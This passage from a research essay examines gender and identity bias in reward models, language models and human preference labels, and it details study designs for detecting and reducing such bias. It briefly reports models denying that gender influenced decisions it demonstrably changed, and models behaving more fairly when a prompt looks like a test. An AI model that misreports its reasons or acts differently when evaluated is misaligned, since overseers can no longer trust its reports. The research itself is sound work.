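The researchers also used sentences about occupations in which only a pronoun changes. Skywork-8B scored the male version higher 73 per cent of the time, while Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version higher 65 per cent of the time. ArmoRM-8B favoured each version almost exactly equally often, yet it had the strongest leaning towards gender stereotypes of the five models in the other test. The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. Adding an explicit instruction to complete the sentence lowered Skywork-8B's figure from 73 to 61 per cent.

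*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) also audited ArmoRM-8B. It found significant gaps in average score between demographic groups in all eight reward models it tested, and ArmoRM-8B was one of the two with the smallest gaps. The same reward model can therefore look fair or biased depending on the audit, and one that shows no bias on pronouns or group averages could still treat harm to men and harm to women differently.

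The two studies also differ on whether better reward models are fairer. The audit of eight models suggests that they are. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 24 and found practically no relationship between a model's RewardBench score and the size of its preference between male and female pronouns (a correlation of −0.09), although models with higher scores avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often. The larger sample deserves more weight, but neither study can establish whether training for a better benchmark score changes bias.

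### How language models choose between people

Users meet language models rather than reward models, and some researchers have tested language models' own choices between people. *Utility Engineering* (2025) presents perhaps the most startling result, a set of exchange rates between human lives. The researchers infer from a model's choices how much utility it assigns to outcomes such as a number of lives in a given country. For each kind of outcome they fit a curve:

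$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

$U_X(N)$ is the utility of $N$ units of $X$, such as $N$ lives in China, and $a_X$ and $b_X$ are the fitted parameters of the curve. An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as a given number of lives in another. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States much less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. When asked directly, the model may answer that it has no such preference.

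The formula can make a slight leaning look enormous. If two countries have curves with the same slope $a$, their utilities are equal when

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} = e^{(b_2 - b_1)/a}$$

The slope measures how strongly the model's preferences depend on the number of lives. In a hypothetical case where $b_2$ exceeds $b_1$ by 0.2, a slope of 0.5 means that about 1.5 lives in the first country are worth one in the second, while a slope of 0.05 means that about 55 are. An extreme exchange rate may therefore come from a model that is barely sensitive to the number of lives, even if the difference between $b_1$ and $b_2$ is small.

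Choices between two groups can't show whether a language model would ignore nationality if given that option, and the two-option questions in Bigman and Gray's surveys have the same limit. Adding an equal-treatment option would show whether the model's exchange rates reflect a policy or only how the model breaks ties.

Two benchmarks from 2026 also lack an equal-treatment option, but the omission matters less because they present each version of a case separately. A model can treat people alike by giving the same answer to both versions.

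In *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, Liu, Yu and Liu (2026) wrote Chinese-language cases from family life, work, education and civic life. In each case, two people propose different decisions that favour different values. The researchers gave one proposal to a man and the other to a woman, then swapped the genders and asked again. They also presented the proposals in both orders, so that a habit of choosing the first option would not look like a gender effect. All seven language models sometimes changed their decision when the genders were swapped.

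| Model | Decisions that changed when the genders changed places | Changed decisions that sided with the woman both times | All decisions that sided with the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.4% | 84.9% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 5.6% | 96.5% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.4% | 98.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0% | 97.8% | 53.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 9.7% | 68.8% | 51.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 9.9% | 77.6% | 52.7% |
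| GLM4-9B | 5.7% | 85.9% | 52.1% |

Qwen3-14B was about 9 percentage points more likely to back a proposal when a woman made it. More than 90 per cent of its decisions did not change with the proposer's gender, but almost all of those that did favoured the woman, so it sided with the woman 54.6 per cent of the time overall. For Llama3.1-8B the effect was about 4 points. These effects are small, but all seven models favoured women, and chance is very unlikely to explain the effect in any of them.

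Liu and colleagues asked the models whether gender had influenced each decision. The models often answered no when changing the genders had changed the decision. Participants in the lifeboat experiment were about as unreliable in reporting the influence of race. The question may have reduced gender's influence on Qwen3-Max, since the share of its decisions that changed rose from 5.6 to 7.4 per cent when the researchers removed the question.

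In these cases, the model can follow the advice of a man or a woman, and neither of them bears a cost. Siding with the woman is consistent with the finding that people associate moral goodness with women's faces, but it doesn't show that the model would accept harm to men more readily than harm to women.

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, come closer to measuring harm. For each of 100 everyday dilemmas, human raters marked which of the two options was better for one particular person. The researchers then asked 14 language models for a decision, first without any details about that person and then with the person's gender and race added. The net score is the percentage of decisions unfavourable to the person that became favourable, minus the percentage of favourable decisions that became unfavourable.

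When the prompt stated identity openly, the average net score was +2.8 for women, +3.1 for non-binary people and +0.5 for men. The gap of about 2 points between women and men is much smaller than in most of the experiments on people. Gemini 3 Flash's net score was 5 points higher for women than for men, while Grok 4.1's was 6 points higher for men than for women. Neither difference is reliable, because each model's scores have a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 points.

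The researchers then hid each person's identity in a logic puzzle that the model had to solve first. Decisions that turned against the person rose by 4.4 points, while decisions that turned in the person's favour rose by only 0.9. Most models inferred the identities correctly more than 93 per cent of the time, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the shift. Shafiei and colleagues call this pattern performative compliance. They argue that safety training has taught models to be careful when a prompt looks like a fairness test, and that models are less careful when they have to infer someone's identity.

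Their explanation is plausible, but the puzzle may simply have distracted the model. After working through seven clues, a model may give less weight to the person in the dilemma, whoever that person is. The average score fell for men, women and non-binary people and for every racial group, which is what distraction would produce. The researchers reply that a general disturbance should raise both kinds of change equally, but distraction need not do so. A puzzle about something irrelevant, such as each person's month of birth, would help to separate the two explanations. If performative compliance is real, a model could pass an identity swap that uses the words "man" and "woman" and fail one that uses names or occupations.

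### Labels and other sources of a tilt

A trained model may treat men and women differently because its labellers were biased, because the language model was already biased before reward training, or both. Reward training only shifts the odds that the language model starts with, so both can affect the final bias. The table gives three hypothetical histories for a model that now saves the woman in the ventilator case 75 per cent of the time.

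| Saved the woman before training on rewards | What the rewards favoured | Saves the woman now |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | The woman | 75% |
| 75% | Neither | 75% |
| 90% | The man | 75% |

In the last row, labellers preferred to save the man, but the finished model still favours the woman. *Utility Engineering*, in its tests of how models value lives by country, and the two 2026 benchmarks test only the finished model, so they cannot tell these histories apart.

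Much of the initial bias probably comes from pretraining, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text before it is trained on preferences. Reward models built from language models go through this stage too. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared 10 leading reward models built from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama language models. The reward models scored single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built from Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built from Llama favored words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom". An earlier study had found the same split between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data.

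Christian and colleagues then looked at the underlying language models. Gemma and Llama already differed in the same direction in the probabilities they gave these words, even before developers had trained them to follow instructions. The researchers also trained their own reward models from both families, using identical data and settings for each. The difference between the families persisted when they varied the source and amount of data.

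This result shows that preference labels don't erase what a model learned earlier. A model trained on many stories in which women and children leave a sinking ship first could therefore score the rescue of a woman higher even if its labellers were impartial. The result doesn't prove that reward models inherit identity effects, because it concerns love and freedom, not people.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez found a similar pattern for stereotypes in their audit. Higher-scoring models tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes, but this association with score disappeared when they compared models only within the same family. They conclude that family predicts avoidance of stereotypes better than benchmark score does. For pronouns, the five reward models they examined closely leaned in different directions although their preference data partly overlapped, so they attribute gender preference mostly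 to the quirks of each training run.

Developers may also create a bias deliberately, or as a by-product of another training goal. If they train a model not to disadvantage women or minorities, it may learn to favour them slightly when a prompt mentions their identity. That would produce the openly stated pattern that Shafiei and colleagues found, in which women did a little better than men, even if no labeller cared more about harm to women.

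Researchers can identify labels as the cause only by changing the labels and keeping everything else the same, as the experiment on job recommendations did. But the bias in that experiment came from a random number generator, and none of the studies in this section measures an identity effect in human preference labels on trade-off decisions. Kumar and colleagues come closest, with real human preferences about legal advice and chatbot answers. Existing public datasets are poorly suited to finding the effect because they seldom include two versions of a case that differ only in who is harmed.

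## Designing labels to detect identity effects

Developers could measure an identity effect in human preference labels with a fairly simple experiment inside an ordinary labelling project. They would write a trade-off case, make a second version by identity swap, show each labeller one version at random, and compare how often each group picks a given draft. The hard parts are making the two versions otherwise equivalent and collecting enough labels.

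### Writing the two versions

In the workplace case, the swap covers the manager's question and both drafts. A stray "his" in the women's version could lead labellers to mark a draft down as careless, so it is worth searching for leftover pronouns. Both versions should also specify how many people suffer, so that labellers don't imagine different numbers.

In the ventilator case, both patients appear in every version. Suppose one is a teacher and the other an accountant. In one version the teacher is a woman and the accountant a man, and in the other the genders are swapped. The researchers compare how often labellers give the teacher the ventilator in each version. A general preference for teachers raises both rates equally, so it cancels out in the comparison.

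Before collecting labels, the researchers check that the harm and the benefit look equally large in both versions. They should ask people other than the labellers, because the question would alert labellers to the purpose of the study. A small check proves little, as the wide margin of error in the workplace experiment showed. An equivalence test is stricter. The researchers choose a margin, such as a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and call the versions equivalent only if the whole 90 per cent interval around the measured difference falls inside it. Young and Matthews (2026) use this test in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, an audit of AI models.

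If severity ratings vary as much as the acceptance ratings did in the workplace experiment (a standard deviation of about 1.5), two truly equal versions need about 620 raters each to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. Widening the margin to half a point reduces this to about 155 each.

If the versions fail, the researchers can state the severity in the text, but they have to leave labellers something to judge. In a pilot, Young and Matthews gave AI models medical cases that included the patient's own pain rating. Two of the four models copied that number every time, and the others copied it in 61 and 83 per cent of their answers. The pilot therefore couldn't have found a bias in how the models judged pain.

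### The estimate and the number of labels

Let $\hat p_M$ be the share of labellers who pick the recommending draft when men suffer, $\hat p_W$ the share when women suffer, and $n_M$ and $n_W$ the numbers of labels. The estimated identity effect and its standard error are

$$\hat\Delta = \hat p_M - \hat p_W, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p_M(1-\hat p_M)}{n_M} + \frac{\hat p_W(1-\hat p_W)}{n_W}}$$

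In the earlier example of 62 and 48 per cent, with 100 labels on each version, the 95 per cent interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from 0.3 to 27.7 points, so the true effect could be negligible or large. Random assignment keeps everything except identity the same on average, which is the same role it plays in the Moral Machine's average marginal component effects.

To plan a study, researchers choose the smallest gap they want to be able to find. The usual convention is an 80 per cent chance of finding it with a test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. The gap must then be 2.80 standard errors wide, where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80 per cent. Solving for the number of labels on each version gives

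$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $p$ is the typical share of labellers who pick the recommending draft. Near 50 per cent, $2p(1-p)$ is 0.5.

| True gap | Labels on each version |
|---|---|
| 14 points | 200 |
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 3 points | 4,360 |
| 1 point | 39,200 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of labels needed to detect it. In the earlier calculations, policy training at a penalty strength of 0.1 could turn a label share of 53 per cent into a probability of 77 per cent. Detecting a 3-point tilt would take nearly 9,000 labels across the two versions, so a modest study could miss a tilt large enough to change a model's behaviour.

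Labelling mistakes shrink the measured gap, so even more labels are needed to detect it. If one label in ten flips at random, finding a true gap of 10 points takes about 610 labels on each version instead of 390. If 98 per cent of labellers recommend a programme regardless of who suffers, there is almost no room for a gap, so researchers should run a small pilot to find cases on which labellers are divided.

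Ten thousand labels on one case can measure an identity effect precisely in that case but can't show whether it holds in others, so Young and Matthews treated the case as the unit of analysis. Their first set had six cases. If identity made no difference, each case would be equally likely to lean either way, and all six would lean the same way in 2 of the 64 possible patterns. The smallest p-value six cases can produce is therefore 0.031, however many answers the researchers collect on each. That is too large to survive a correction for testing seven identities at once.

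### One version per labeller

Showing every labeller both versions can understate an identity effect, though it looks more efficient because each person serves as their own comparison. The first version can influence both answers, as it may have done for the students who read both versions of the trolley story. If nine labellers in ten repeat their first answer, a 14-point effect shows up as 1.4 points.

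Researchers who have already shown people both versions can still use the data if they randomised the order. The first answers alone form an experiment with separate groups. The second answers show how many people treat the two cases equally when they can easily recall the first.

Spacing the versions out might help keep labellers from recognising them. Ghafouri and colleagues advise leaving at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat, and preferably putting the two in different sessions. They intended this for spotting unreliable labellers and don't test whether 20 is enough. A story about a man thrown off a lifeboat is probably easier to remember than an ordinary request to a chatbot, so it may need a wider gap.

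Splitting the versions between labellers is safer. With 20 cases, half of the labellers see men harmed in the first ten and women harmed in the rest, and the other half see the reverse. No labeller sees the same case twice, but each judges cases of both kinds, so a lenient labeller raises both shares without changing the gap between them.

Showing each labeller some cases that harm men and some that harm women greatly reduces the number of labels needed. If any two labels from one person have a correlation of 0.1 and each labeller judges 20 cases, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 350 labels on each version with this split, provided the effect is similar across labellers. It would take about 1,140 if each labeller saw only cases that harm men or only cases that harm women. Unrelated tasks between the cases make the pattern harder for labellers to notice.

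### Names and explicit statements

A phrase such as "a few male employees" makes clear who is harmed, but it may also reveal to labellers what the study is about. A name is less conspicuous but also less reliable, because it hints at class, age and region, and readers can misread it, as about a third did with Tyrone Payton. If 30 per cent of labellers miss the cue and treat both versions alike, a 10-point effect shrinks to 7 points and the study needs about 800 labels on each version. Names also suit the ventilator case better than the workplace case, where the people harmed are an unnamed group.

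Young and Matthews used both kinds of cue in November 2026. They tested AI models instead of human labellers, but the design would work with people. In the first study, four models that anyone can download read six cases of acute pain, rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller. The patient was a man or woman of one of four races. Some prompts stated race and sex outright ("a 38-year-old Black woman"), while others gave only a name and an age, with two names for each combination of race and sex. The researchers compared each answer with the answer for a White man with the same condition.

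No difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, with either kind of cue. The model Gemma 3 came closest. Given only names, it rated the pain of all seven other groups slightly higher than that of White men. Most of this gap came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker, which had the lowest average of all 16 names, at 7.67. Todd Walsh averaged 7.77, in line with the rest. The other groups scored 0.13 points above Greg Baker and only 0.01 above Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only White male name in the study, the researchers might have concluded that the model rated White men's pain lower than everyone else's. They didn't formally test the difference between the two names, so Greg Baker's low score could itself be chance.

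The second study covered 17 models in 24 configurations and added 50 cases written by a clinician. None of its 1,386 comparisons survived correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six survived correction within a single model, and all six favoured Black patients in prompts that stated race outright. Young and Matthews suggest models may respond to the explicit word, perhaps because developers have trained them to take care with it. Their figures support this only mildly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain 0.15 points higher than White men's when the prompt stated race and 0.14 points higher when it gave only a name, although only the first difference survived the within-model correction.

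A study that uses only two names per group can detect that one is unusual, but it can't estimate how much the effect varies between names. For the clinician's cases, the audit used ten first names for each group. A study of human labellers should use a similar number, and should also ask separate readers what race, age and class they infer from each name. If stating identity explicitly has a different effect from implying it with a name, the researchers should report both effects, because real prompts contain both kinds of cue.

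### Opposed effects among labellers

To find groups of labellers whose opposite effects cancel out, researchers add an interaction term, which measures how much the identity effect differs between the groups:

$$P(R) = \alpha + \beta M + \gamma G + \delta MG$$

$P(R)$ is the probability that a labeller picks the recommending draft. $M$ is 1 if men suffer and 0 if women do, and $G$ is 1 if the labeller is a woman and 0 if a man. With $\beta$ as the coefficient on $M$ and $\delta$ as the coefficient on $M \times G$, the identity effect is $\beta$ among male labellers and $\beta + \delta$ among female labellers.

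| Labellers | Recommend when men suffer | Recommend when women suffer | Identity effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 60% | −10 points |
| Women | 60% | 45% | +15 points |
| Equal mix | 55% | 52.5% | +2.5 points |

Finding the 2.5-point average effect would take about 6,300 labels on each version, while finding the 25-point difference between men and women would take about 250. Smaller interactions need many more labels. With two equal groups, the standard error of $\delta$ is twice that of the overall effect, so finding a 10-point difference between the groups takes about 1,570 labels on each version. Researchers should name the few groups they will compare before they see the data, because if they test twenty traits, at least one will probably look significant by chance.

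The equation fails if nobody recorded the trait that divides the labellers. A labeller-level model avoids this problem by giving each labeller their own general leniency and identity effect, then estimating how widely the identity effects vary. Each labeller has to judge many cases. Someone who judges ten cases that harm men and ten that harm women has a personal gap with a standard error of about 22 points, which is far too large to justify calling that person biased. With about a hundred labellers, though, researchers could tell whether the personal gaps vary more than chance would explain.

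Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) explain in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that ordinary regression is wrong for such data because labels from one person resemble each other, as do labels on one case, and these two groupings overlap. They fitted models that allow for both, and for interactions between the raters' traits and the content, to safety ratings by 252 people of 1,340 conversations with a chatbot. In one conversation, a user talked about going to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot answered cheerfully. Of the 23 Black raters, 70 per cent called the conversation unsafe, against 36 per cent of the 25 White raters. The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so the gap is probably larger than usual. The gap is also a difference between raters rather than an identity effect.

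Developers need to record a code for each labeller, the version they saw, the order of the drafts and cases, and the time. They should also record traits that earlier experiments linked to identity effects, especially gender and politics, and race and nationality where the cases involve them. It is better to ask about these traits after the labelling, so that the questions don't affect the labels.

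Even a long questionnaire will not capture most of the differences between labellers. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 prompts were, and collected 10 demographic and 21 psychological measures from each person. These traits explained 2.3 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 6.9 per cent with combinations of traits included, while features of the prompts explained 27 per cent. Age or politics alone will therefore seldom identify the labellers with a strong identity effect, so there is good reason to collect enough labels from each person for a labeller-level model.

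### What PRISM and DICES can support

Two public datasets record unusually detailed information about their labellers. For the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants' profiles also cover ethnicity and education, but not political orientation. Each held up to six conversations with language models and scored the responses on a slider from 1 to 100.

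PRISM can't support the test because its participants wrote their own prompts, so two people almost never judged the same case, let alone two versions that differ only in who suffers. Comparing prompts about harm to men with prompts about harm to women wouldn't solve this. Kirk and colleagues found that some groups raise certain topics more often than others, so a gap in scores could come from the topic or from the kind of person who raises it.

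DICES comes closer. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans each rate the same 350 conversations for safety, and kept the 104 raters whose work looked reliable. The raters reported their gender, race and age afterward. Since everyone rated every conversation, differences between groups of raters can't come from which conversations they saw. But the conversations are attempts to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, few are likely to involve a trade-off, and none has a swapped version. The raters also answered yes, no or unsure to safety questions instead of choosing between two responses.

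The design is still a good model. Suppose developers wrote 350 trade-off cases in two versions and split them among 104 labellers, so that 52 people saw each version of each case. The difference between versions on a single case would have a standard error of about 10 points, too large to be useful alone. Together, the cases would supply 18,200 labels for each version, enough to detect an average effect of about 1.5 points among those labellers. Effects within subgroups would be harder to detect. DICES has only 13 to 25 raters in each racial group, so a few people with strong views could determine a group's result.

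### Unstable answers

Some labellers change their answers for reasons unrelated to identity. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for people who had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once, and found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.

Wording can also shift a whole group's average rating. In the PluriHarms data, two prompts that asked in different words how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems had average harm ratings of 79.6 and 64.7. If one prompt had mentioned a male engineer and the other a female one, the 15-point gap would have looked like an identity effect. For two other pairs of equivalent prompts, the averages differed by about a point or less, so the effect of wording is hard to predict. Researchers can guard against this by writing several paraphrases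 of each case and swapping the identity in every one. They can also add a control version that changes an irrelevant detail, such as the city, and measure the gap that produces.

It is tempting to measure the identity effect by counting how many answers change when identity changes, and to compare this with how many change when the same version comes up twice. This is a weak test. Take two independent labels, from different people. The chance that they disagree is higher when they come from different versions than when they come from the same one, but the difference is only

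$$[p_M(1-p_W) + p_W(1-p_M)] - [p_M(1-p_M) + p_W(1-p_W)] = (p_M - p_W)^2$$

With shares of 62 and 48 per cent, two labels disagree 50.5 per cent of the time if they come from different versions and 48.5 per cent, on average, if they come from the same version. A 14-point identity effect therefore adds only 2 points of disagreement. Young and Matthews found that changing the patient's identity changed a model's answer slightly more often than asking the same question again did, by a median of half a point. For a yes-or-no decision, that would be consistent with gaps of about 7 points on individual cases, in either direction. The average differences they report, which take direction into account, are better evidence that the effects were small.

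Another approach is to remove inconsistent labellers. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent raters in PluriHarms flipped the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts, but their appendix suggests the figure is about 11 per cent. They drew five raters at a time and compared the majority label with the one from all raters. Labels changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The reported figure appears to be the sum of the two (28 prompts, or 18.7 per cent), although only the first count measures the effect of filtering. The less consistent half also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so removing them raises the average harm rating.

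PluriHarms measures a labeller's consistency by comparing how widely their ratings spread across prompts on one theme with how widely they spread across random prompts. But it deliberately mixes mild and serious prompts, so someone who carefully tells them apart also has a wide spread. This problem matters even more in an identity study. A labeller who accepts harm to men and rejects the same harm to women gives answers that vary a good deal within the theme, so the filter could remove that labeller, which would also remove the effect the study is looking for.

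Showing a labeller the same version twice is a better test of consistency, because identity can't explain a change in their answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats for each labeller, so each person must give roughly 190 labels or more. In their example, the repeats add $250 to a budget of $5,000. Researchers can then report the identity effect with and without the inconsistent labellers. They probably can't screen these people out in advance, because age, gender, politics and personality predicted almost none of the inconsistency in either dataset.

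### What a null result shows

A finding of "no significant difference" in the labels is compatible with a very large difference in the trained model. Suppose a study with 390 labels on each version finds no gap. The 95 per cent interval still runs from about −7 to +7 points, so the true shares favouring the programme could be 53.5 per cent when men suffer and 46.5 per cent when women do. A policy that starts from even odds and trains on those shares at a penalty strength of 0.1 would recommend the programme about 80 per cent of the time when men suffer and 20 per cent when women do.

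An equivalence test makes the claim precise but needs many labels. Showing that the gap is smaller than 5 points takes about 1,700 labels on each version. Showing that it is smaller than 1 point, which would keep the gap in that policy below roughly 10 points, takes about 43,000. Few developers will pay for that many, so they should also test the trained model with identity swaps, which costs much less than questioning people. Young and Matthews analysed 58,080 model answers, and the fees for the models they didn't run themselves came to $14.68.

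Some null results contain almost no information because the labels barely vary. For each of the six cases in the first study, one small model in the audit gave the same pain rating every time, whoever the patient was. In 9 of the 17 configurations that read the clinician's cases, the model offered White men an opioid at least 95 per cent of the time, which left little room to favour anyone else. Young and Matthews therefore treat their opioid results as an absence of evidence. In their first study, they couldn't rule out differences of about 20 points. A null result also applies only to the cases, cues and labellers in the study, and without an interaction term or a labeller-level model it doesn't rule out effects in different groups that cancel each other out.

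### Auditing labels that already exist

Developers with a finished dataset can start by searching it for trade-off cases that state who is harmed. If the data include labeller codes, they can compare the labels on cases that harm men with those on cases that harm women, adjusting for the topic, the size of the harm and the labeller. This comparison can only screen for bias, because in real prompts harm to men may often involve soldiers and harm to women may often involve pregnancy, and no adjustment removes such differences completely. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the most widely used preference datasets also lack repeated items, so developers can't tell how stable the answers were.

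Relabelling a sample gives a much better answer. The developers take, say, 200 of these cases with their original pairs of responses and write a swapped version of each. They send both versions to new labellers under the original instructions, and each labeller sees only one version of any case. With five labels on each version of each case, there are 1,000 labels per version, enough to detect an average gap of about 6 points. At 50 cents a label, the price in Ghafouri and colleagues' example, the 2,000 labels cost $1,000.

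The new labellers may differ from the old ones, which the developers can check by comparing the new labels on the unswapped cases with the labels already in the dataset. If the two sets disagree widely, the audit's results apply to the new labellers and are weak evidence about the data that trained the model. If they agree, any gap between the versions probably exists in the old labels too, although the old labellers might still have reacted differently to the swap.

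## Designing labels to limit identity effects

A developer whose audit finds an unwanted identity effect can change what labellers read, which answers they may give, how training uses those answers, or who the labellers are. Few of these changes work in every case, because identity can affect the scores through the response, as in the ventilator case, or through the prompt, as in the workplace case.

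The workplace figures from earlier serve as a test. Labellers recommended the programme 62 per cent of the time when men suffered and 48 per cent when women did. At a penalty strength of 0.1, the trained policy recommended it 99 per cent of the time when men suffered and 31 per cent when women did.

### Removing identity details

The simplest remedy is to remove identity from the case before labellers see it. "A few male employees" becomes "a few employees", and the man and woman who need the ventilator become patient A and patient B. Labellers then don't know anyone's gender, so it can't affect their labels by either route, and the change has almost no downside.

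Removing gender from patient descriptions fails when other details suggest it. If patient A is still a nurse and patient B a builder, most labellers will picture a woman and a man. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine labellers in ten picture the nurse as a woman, one in ten pictures the builder as a woman, and all respond to the gender they picture. Then 80 per cent of the identity effect remains, so a 14-point effect shrinks only to about 11 points. The remaining effect is also harder to detect because it looks like a preference for nurses.

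Even a carefully designed medical study can include proxies for identity. Freedman and colleagues left race out of their kidney patient profiles so that the algorithm could not learn to use it, and warned that subtler bias could remain. The profiles still included how much each patient drank. Men drink more than women on average, so a rule that favours light drinkers will tend to favour women, even though no participant knew any patient's gender. Some laypeople notice this kind of problem. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney. A few objected to counting criminal records because doing so could worsen existing discrimination, and one wanted caution about obesity because it can reflect poverty.

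Deleting identifying details can also change labellers' judgements. In the footbridge and bombing experiments, people were more willing to harm someone unidentified. Labellers may therefore accept more harm to anonymous victims than to anyone they could picture.

Identity sometimes affects the right answer. If a trial drug could harm an undetected pregnancy, deleting the participants' sex removes medical information that the labeller needs. The developer can instead state the relevant fact ("some participants may be pregnant") and leave out other identity details.

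Removing identity details from the scenarios shown to labellers stops them from adding an identity bias, but it can't correct one the reward model already has from pretraining. Labels collected this way don't train the model in how to treat identity, so the existing bias remains when users mention men and women.

### An equal-treatment option

Developers can let labellers mark a comparison as a tie or say that gender should not decide it. These options help only on the response route. In the workplace case, both drafts concern the same people, so a tie means that the drafts are equally good and gives no information about the other version.

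The Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties. A common fix, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes, counts a tie as half a win for each side. In reward-model training, a tie then becomes half a label in favour of each draft. The penalty is the same as for an even split between labellers and is smallest when the two scores are equal, so every tie pulls the scores together. If a share $w$ of labellers choose the draft that saves the woman and a share $t$ call a tie, the target win rate for that draft is $w + t/2$.

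When Bigman and Gray let people choose equal treatment, 97.9 per cent did. Even if all the others had saved the women, splitting the equal-treatment answers evenly would put the woman's share at 0.021 + 0.4895, or 51.05 per cent. The score gap would be 0.04, compared with 1.96 when people had to choose whom to save. The table also includes their second study, which used blunter wording, and assumes in each case that everyone who rejected equal treatment saved the women.

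| Answers on offer | Chose equal treatment | Score gap in favour of women | Policy saves the woman at $b = 0.1$, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the men or save the women | not offered | 1.96 | over 99.9% |
| The same, or treat them equally | 97.9% | at most 0.04 | at most 60% |
| The same, or ignore personal features | 92.6% | at most 0.15 | at most 81% |

The option removes nearly all of the gap in the scores, but strong optimisation can turn the remaining gap into a visible bias. In the last row, fewer than 8 people in 100 could be enough to make the policy save the woman four times out of five.

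The benefit also depends on what developers do with the ties. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists three standard ways to handle a tie: give each side half a win, give each side a full win, or drop it. Dropping ties would undo the remedy, because if the 2.1 per cent who rejected equal treatment split as the forced-choice participants did, the remaining labels would again give a gap of 1.96.

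*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) builds two older models that give ties their own probability into preference training. In the Rao-Kupper model, a labeller calls a tie when the difference between the options falls below some threshold. In the Davidson model, the scores fix the ratio between the two win probabilities, however many ties there are. Bigman and Gray's question about age shows how much the choice of method matters. When equal treatment was an option, 22.2 per cent chose to save the children, 0.5 per cent chose to save the elderly people and 77.3 per cent chose equal treatment. The table shows the gap that each method would give if it fitted this one question exactly.

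| How training treats the 77.3 per cent | Score gap in favour of children |
|---|---|
| A full win to each side | 0.25 |
| Half a win to each side | 0.44 |
| Rao-Kupper model | 2.02 |
| Davidson model | 3.79 |
| Dropped | 3.79 |

The forced version of the question gives a gap of 3.20, so offering equal treatment and then discarding the ties produces a stronger preference for children than never offering it. A developer would normally fit one tie setting to a whole dataset, which would change the figures for the two formulas. Both formulas are meant to describe ties more faithfully than half-labels do, but the cruder half-labels are better at limiting an identity effect. Even with half-labels, a gap of 0.44 leads to a policy that saves the child 99 per cent of the time at $b = 0.1$, although most people asked for equal treatment.

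Half-labels also assume that people who call a tie have no leaning. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested this with 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. A group of 60 people had to pick a patient, and another 62 could also choose to flip a coin. The group that had to pick gave 83.4 per cent of its votes to the more popular patient. The other group gave that patient 581 votes and the less popular one 74, and chose the coin 275 times. Splitting the coin votes evenly gives the popular patient 77.3 per cent, which is below the first group's figure, and dropping them gives 88.7 per cent, which is above it. Many of the people who chose the coin therefore probably leaned towards the popular patient. The paper's statistical test appears to treat each person's 15 answers as independent, which would make the result look firmer than it is.

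A half-label discards a person's leaning toward one option. This is a flaw for most preferences, but it is the intended effect for gender, because people who choose equal treatment are choosing not to act on that leaning.

A tie button can still be ambiguous. McElfresh and colleagues list several reasons why people don't choose, including that the options seem equal, that neither is good enough, and that each is better in a different way. In the ventilator case, a labeller might also press it because the two drafts are equally well written. Separate buttons for "equally good answers" and "gender should not decide this" would be easy to add. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports gains from modelling ties, but its experiments had no human-labelled ties because such data are slow and expensive to collect, so they don't show how well labellers would use these buttons.

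Developers who replace human labellers with language models should not count on a coin-flip option to limit identity effects. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked several language models which patient should get a kidney in *Who Gets the Kidney?* and found that the models rarely chose a coin flip when it was available. On 14 questions without that option, people picked the less popular patient 17 per cent of the time, while the models in the comparison did so 0.2 to 6 per cent of the time. Further training on a small number of human decisions made the models express indecision more often, though still not in the way people do.

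### Mirrored copies

Developers can also leave the labelling process alone and change the data afterwards. For every labelled case, they add a copy with the identities swapped and the label unchanged. If a labeller gave the ventilator to a teacher who was a woman, the copy records that the teacher, now a man, gets it.

Adding a copy of each comparison with the genders exchanged, and keeping the same response as the winner, removes the identity effect completely on the response route. If women win 61 per cent of the original comparisons, they win 39 per cent of the copies, and the average is 50 per cent. The same holds for any starting share, so Bigman and Gray's 87.7 per cent would also become 50.

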